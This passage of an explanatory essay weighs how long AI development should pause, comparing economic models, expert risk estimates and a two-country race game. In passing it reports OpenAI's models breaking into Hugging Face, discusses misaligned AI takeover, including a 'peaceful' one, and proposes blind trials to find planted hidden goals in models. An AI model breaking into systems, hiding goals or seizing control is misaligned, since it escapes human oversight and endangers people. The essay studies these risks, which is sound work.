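Here *A* is all the hazard still ahead, *m* is the monthly rate at which research lowers it, *w* is the monthly hazard of running the present model, and *δ* is the length of the pause in months. The first month of pausing lowers later hazard by about *mA* and adds about *w*. At the start of takeoff, with safety research at its usual 5% share, *mA* is 0.119 and *w* is 0.002, so pausing is clearly worthwhile.

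A month of research reduces the danger still ahead and the danger of running the present model by the same proportion. The second month of a pause therefore removes less risk and adds less risk than the first, but it still removes about 50 times as much as it adds. The same is true of every later month, so the company should end the pause only when its lead runs out. After about month 16 of takeoff, even the first month of a pause would add more risk than it removes, so the company shouldn't pause at all.

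Bostrom gets intermediate delays because, in his model, research doesn't reduce the harm from waiting. People keep dying of other causes at the same rate, however far the risk from AI has fallen.

If you add Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year to Gan's model of a pause at the start of takeoff, the best length for the pause becomes about 47 months. A company with only a 12-month lead should still use all of it. So even people who worry about delay for Bostrom's reasons might want to use up a short lead, and they would disagree with other supporters of a pause only if a much longer pause were possible.

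The all-or-nothing result doesn't apply if the company can choose a different pace after the pause, or if it also cares about its customers' losses. The result also doesn't mean every company should pause at the start. In one version, stronger models make safety research up to three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn at the beginning no longer applies by the end. The best 12-month pause then starts after about nine months and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. The difference is small, so timing matters less than whether the company pauses at all.

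### Adaptive speed limits

Gan's regulator knows how the danger rises as AI improves, but real regulators might not. They also might not know how a company is learning about the dangers or how much it cares about them. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask what such a regulator should do.

In their model, people learn about a technology both by developing it further, which is risky because they can't undo the development, and by waiting, which delays benefits they want soon. Slowing down now keeps open the option of stopping later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous.

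Koh and Sanguanmoo favour an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on the pace of development that can change over time. They prove that this rule is robust to how the company learns, what it wants, or both. Gan describes the result as the best guarantee in the worst case, so the regulator can choose this kind of rule without first finding out what the company knows.

They also prove that no other robust rule is *time-consistent*. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator would still want to follow it later. A five-year pause would not be time-consistent if, for example, a regulator promised it to make a company take safety seriously, but wanted to end it after two years once the company had done so. If the company expects this, the promise has little effect. Time-consistency matters a lot for a slowdown that might last through several governments.

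The theorems support the adaptive slowdown's basic idea of changing the pace over time. They don't show that AI development should be slower than it is today, and they don't determine the right speed, which depends on how large the dangers and benefits are.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a six-month pause now looks premature, because more powerful AI has not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from developing it. They published this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Good results since 2023 also don't prove that the danger was small, since a bad gamble can still turn out well.

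### The number nobody has measured

All three models leave out most of what rivals might do. Bostrom discusses competition but leaves it out of his calculations, and *Technology Speed Limits* is about how to regulate a single firm. Gan represents the rival by a fixed 12-month limit on delay. In reality, the rival might slow down too, or speed up when it saw the leader pause. (Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* does model a rival country.)

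Gan also assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the company does. Under the version of learn-then-replay that leaves an 8% risk, the company would have no customers for 30 months while its computing power grew 32-fold. Probably only a government or very patient investors would pay for this.

Some of Gan's results don't depend much on his inputs. The thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same whether the risk at full speed is 25%, 10% or 5%, provided the regulator lowers the ceiling to match. If takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months instead of 18, the thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but customers then lose 43% of five years' value under learn-then-replay.

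The results depend much more on whether early research still applies to later models. If half of that research no longer applies by the end of takeoff, learn-then-replay needs a productivity of 1.07 to succeed, so it would fail even at the fitted value.

The fitted productivity is uncertain because it comes from a guess about how well regulation would work. If the same regulation cut the risk only from 75% to 60%, Gan's method would give less than half the productivity. Bostrom's model has the same weakness, since he chose the rates at which research lowers the risk.

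Existing experiments measure progress on particular failures. OpenAI greatly reduced one known failure after the Hugging Face break-in, but nobody knows how much of the total danger comes from failures of that kind. A company could fix many such problems and still do little about the ones most likely to cause a catastrophe.

Researchers could get a rough proxy for safety productivity from the blind trials suggested earlier. If the team looking for hidden goals missed 40% of them this year and 20% after another year of research, researchers would have halved one source of danger in a year. They could then try the same methods on the next generation of models to see how much of the improvement carried over. Planted goals may be unusually easy to find, so the result would probably overstate safety productivity, and a regulator who needs the lowest plausible value would have to allow for that.

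## Why people who agree on the risk prefer opposite speeds

Matthew Barnett and Ryan Greenblatt roughly agree on the risk from AI but disagree about how fast it should advance. In an online exchange, Barnett put the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at about 4%, and Greenblatt put it at about 6%. Barnett, who opposed a long pause in the 2023 debate, now wants AI to advance faster, though he acknowledges that most effective altruists disagree with him. Greenblatt would slow AI down by about two years if takeoff would otherwise be fast.

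| | Barnett | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes extinction within 30 years | About 4% | About 6% |
| Chance of a hostile AI takeover | Unlikely | About 30% |
| What a pause would do to the risk | One year would barely change it | Two well-timed years would cut takeover risk by a third to a half |
| What a pause would do to political power | Concentrate it | Probably spread it out |

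Greenblatt and Barnett agree about the risk of extinction but not about other ways of losing control. Greenblatt gets his 6% by multiplying an 85% chance that someone builds AI powerful enough to transform the world, a 30% chance that misaligned AI then takes over, and a 25% chance that the takeover ends in extinction. He thinks a takeover would be very bad even if people survived it, about as bad as three-fifths of humanity dying. Barnett also objects to a violent takeover but would welcome a peaceful one, in which AI systems gained legal rights and people hired them to run society.

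This affects how much risk a delay must remove to be worthwhile. Greenblatt supposes that a year's delay does as much harm as 0.5% of people dying, so he thinks it is worthwhile if it removes about one-fortieth of the takeover risk. Someone who accepted the same estimate of harm but put the chance of extinction at only 4% would want the delay to remove one-eighth of that risk, five times as large a share.

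They also disagree about what researchers would do with the time. Like Belrose, Barnett thinks a pause would break the feedback loop that safety research depends on. Greenblatt replies that a fast takeoff would break it too, because people might have only a few months to work with AI capable enough for a handoff before they had to make one. He roughly estimates that a two-year delay would give researchers ten times as long at that stage and ten times the share of the effort, so they could do about 100 times as much alignment work. Companies could still put AI to new uses during the delay, as long as they didn't make it more generally capable.

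Greenblatt suggests that governments slow AI down only as much as necessary to leave at least two and a half years between AI that can automate AI research and AI far beyond human ability. If takeoff would take longer than that anyway, they wouldn't need to slow it down at all. He may have become more worried since the exchange. The episode summary for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026) puts his estimate of the chance of some form of AI takeover by 2040 at roughly 35–40%.

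People who agree on the chance of losing control can still disagree about how hard alignment is. One commenter estimated the risk at 40.5% by assuming a 50% chance of AGI within ten years, a 90% chance that superintelligence soon follows, and a 90% chance that people then lose control. Someone who is certain that superintelligence is coming but thinks people have a 60% chance of controlling it would report nearly the same risk, 40%. The commenter calls alignment a "fairy tale" and supports a permanent halt, while the other person might want only a year or two of extra work.

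### How much each extra year helps

Suppose two people agree that the risk is 50% today and that ten years of safety work would lower it to 10%. They might still disagree about when the improvement would come:

| Length of delay | Remaining risk if gains come early | Remaining risk if gains come late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1 year | 30% | 49.6% |
| 2 years | 20% | 48.4% |
| 5 years | 11% | 40% |
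| 8 years | 10% | 24% |
| 10 years | 10% | 10% |

In the early-gains column, each year removes half of the remaining risk that ten years of work can remove. In the late-gains column, the total reduction grows with the square of the time, so two years reduce the risk four times as much as one. The benefit of delay is *concave* in the first column, meaning each extra year helps less than the one before, and *convex* in the second, meaning each extra year helps more.

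Now suppose that each year of delay does as much harm as six percentage points of risk, perhaps because people die in the meantime or a careless rival gets closer. Someone who expects early gains should end the delay after two years, because the third year would remove only five points. Someone who expects late gains shouldn't delay at all, because ten years would remove 40 points of risk but do as much harm as 60.

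If each year of delay loses only three points, the person who expects early gains wants a three-year delay. The person who expects late gains now wants the full ten years, and any delay shorter than seven and a half years would do more harm than good. A small change in the yearly loss can therefore move this person from wanting no delay to wanting a very long one, without ever making them want a short one.

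The two people would also choose differently between a short delay that is certain and a long one that might fail. For example, they might have to choose between a guaranteed two-year pause and a treaty with an even chance of lasting ten years or collapsing immediately. The treaty leaves an average risk of 30% whether the gains come early or late. The pause leaves 20% if they come early and 48% if they come late. So someone who expects late gains has a reason to work for a treaty that might collapse, even if a short pause is available.

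### Why later years might matter more

Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher who writes about AI and philosophy, wants to pause AI development for several decades and enhance human intelligence. He debated the value of shorter pauses with the philosopher William MacAskill, who also wants to slow takeoff and favours pausing when AI is near human level. Dai says his case for a long pause doesn't depend on later years of a pause being worth more than earlier ones, but he gives three reasons why they might be.

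**Several problems may all need solving.** Dai thinks a good future requires more than keeping control of AI. People may also need to understand consciousness well enough to treat AI systems properly, stop AI from concentrating power, and protect themselves from AI that is very good at persuasion. If failing at any one of these would lose most of the future's value, progress on all of them counts for little until each is likely to succeed. With five independent problems, the numbers look like this:

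| Chance of solving each problem | Chance of solving all five | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | |
| 65% | 12% | 8 points |
| 80% | 33% | 21 points |
| 95% | 77% | 45 points |

Each row shows the same 15-point improvement on every problem, but the last improvement is worth more than five times as much as the first.

If a pause lasts long enough for people with enhanced intelligence to grow up and join alignment research, each new group could speed up the work a lot. If the pause ended just before they were ready, the research would get none of this help.

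With enough intellectual progress, humanity might reach a threshold where it starts making nearly optimal decisions about AI, such as pausing until the overall risk was acceptable. The last bit of effort needed to reach that threshold would then be extremely valuable.

MacAskill expects the opposite pattern, with the value of a slowdown rising no faster than the logarithm of takeoff's length. On a logarithmic curve, every doubling is worth the same, so stretching takeoff from six months to a year does as much good as stretching it from 10 years to 20, which adds 20 times as much time and would be far harder to achieve. He thinks the real curve probably flattens even faster, because most research works this way and nobody can do better than solving a problem completely. A short delay also keeps people from being taken by surprise.

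He adds that nobody knows how hard these problems are, which is another reason to expect early gains from a delay. Suppose a problem is equally likely to take one, two, four, eight, 16 or 32 years. A one-year delay has a 17% chance of being enough. Extending the delay from 16 years to 32 adds the same 17 points but takes another 16 years. Only someone confident that the work will take longer would consider a short pause useless.

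Dai's argument about multiple problems is also weaker if each problem gets harder to improve on over time. His example uses four problems, each with a 50% chance of success at the start and a chance of failure that halves every ten units of time. If the units are years, the chance of solving all four rises from 6% to 32% after one decade, 59% after two and 77% after three. Each additional year adds more than the one before only during the first decade, and after that it adds less. Having several problems still makes short pauses look less valuable, but it doesn't by itself justify waiting indefinitely.

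The argument also assumes that the problems are independent and that partial success is worth little. If one advance would solve all five problems, the chance of complete success would rise in equal steps. MacAskill objects to making the goal to solve every problem to an acceptable standard, and prefers to judge each action by how much good it can be expected to do. For example, he thinks companies could direct AI towards these problems months earlier than they otherwise would. Dai shares Soares's worry that such research might only make people confident in wrong answers.

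### What you expect a rival to do

People who agree about both the risk and the value of extra time can still disagree about a rival. Carlsmith's race between two countries, described earlier, shows why. The table gives the chance of extinction, assuming that your country finishes first if it rushes:

| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You wait** | 10% | 60% |
| **You rush** | 50% | 50% |

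Rushing carries a 50% risk either way. If *q* is the chance that the rival rushes, the risk from waiting is:

10% + 50% × *q*

This reaches 50% when *q* is 80%, so someone who wants only to avoid extinction should wait unless they are more than 80% sure that the rival will rush. Two officials could accept every number in the table and still disagree, because one who put *q* at 90% would race while one who put it at 50% would wait. The first official might switch to waiting after a successful round of inspections, without changing any belief about alignment.

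Most people also care who wins. The next table shows how this changes the answer, assuming that if both countries wait, the result is worth halfway between a victory for you and a victory for the rival:

| Value to you of a safe world led by the rival, compared with one you lead | How sure you must be that the rival will rush before you do |
|---|---|
| Equal | 80% |
| Half | 37% |
| None | You should rush whatever it does |

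The last row is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith argues that AI development may be closer to a *stag hunt*, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. Both waiting and both racing can then be stable, so the outcome depends heavily on what each side believes about the other. Someone who sees a prisoner's dilemma will think a slowdown needs strong enforcement, while someone who sees a stag hunt may think good evidence of the rival's intentions could be enough.

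Waiting could be best even if the rival rushes. Suppose your AI wouldn't protect the world from the rival's AI, so both would have to be safe. If their failures were independent, the risk would be 80% if both countries rushed and 60% if only the rival did. However, Carlsmith warns that a government that didn't believe in the danger might race regardless of what others did, and might not want a mutual slowdown.

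### Dangers of waiting and future generations

Suppose two people agree that another year of safety work would lower the risk from AI from 20% to 19.7%. One considers only people now alive and would rather not wait, because about 0.75% of them will die during the year, which outweighs the 0.3-point reduction in risk. The other cares mostly about whether humanity survives, and would wait if the yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe is 0.1%, as Carlsmith estimates. *Guys I might be an e/acc*, whose title refers to a movement for faster technological progress, suggests that support for a pause may depend on how much someone values humanity's lasting future. It adds that if the risk is high enough, a pause may make sense just for the sake of people now alive.

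The person who cares about humanity's survival would change their mind if the other dangers rose to 1% a year. Carlsmith thinks this could happen as AI makes biological weapons easier to develop, and sees this as a reason to pause earlier, before AI gives many people that ability. But weaker AI might help defend against such dangers and make a long wait safer. There is also less reason to hurry if superintelligence would leave some of the dangers in place.

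### When people who disagree about the risk want the same pace

People can also want the same delay while disagreeing widely about the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* notes that some people support an indefinite moratorium because they think doom is almost certain, while others think even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation would justify one. Lukas Gloor argues in *AI pause can be the best course of action* that a pause could be right even if the risk were only 5%. PauseAI tells visitors to its website that they will probably agree that AI companies should be restrained, whatever their own estimate of the risk.

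One reason is that many people limit how much risk they will accept. Someone who won't accept more than a 1% chance of catastrophe will oppose going ahead whether the risk is 5% or 95%. Buck Shlegeris said in 2023 that AI companies following a safety plan he had described would still face a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover. He called this totally unacceptable and said he would feel much safer if the automation of research took a decade instead of a year. The AI Futures Project wants a similar slowdown, but in its example the risk at full speed is 75%.

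People who disagree about the current risk can also prefer the same wait if they expect safety research to progress at different speeds. In the minimal model with a yearly hazard of 0.1%, someone who puts the current risk at 10% and expects it to fall by about a tenth each year should wait about 23 years. So should someone who puts it at 90% but expects it to fall by about a fifth each year.

Some differences in stated risk come from different guesses about what governments will do. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, gives humanity a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe, but most of that is the chance that "we can pause". If, say, 50 of those 60 percentage points depended on a pause, the risk without one would be 80%. His 40% risk estimate is well below Yudkowsky's, but part of the gap may come from his hope that governments will adopt the pause they both support.
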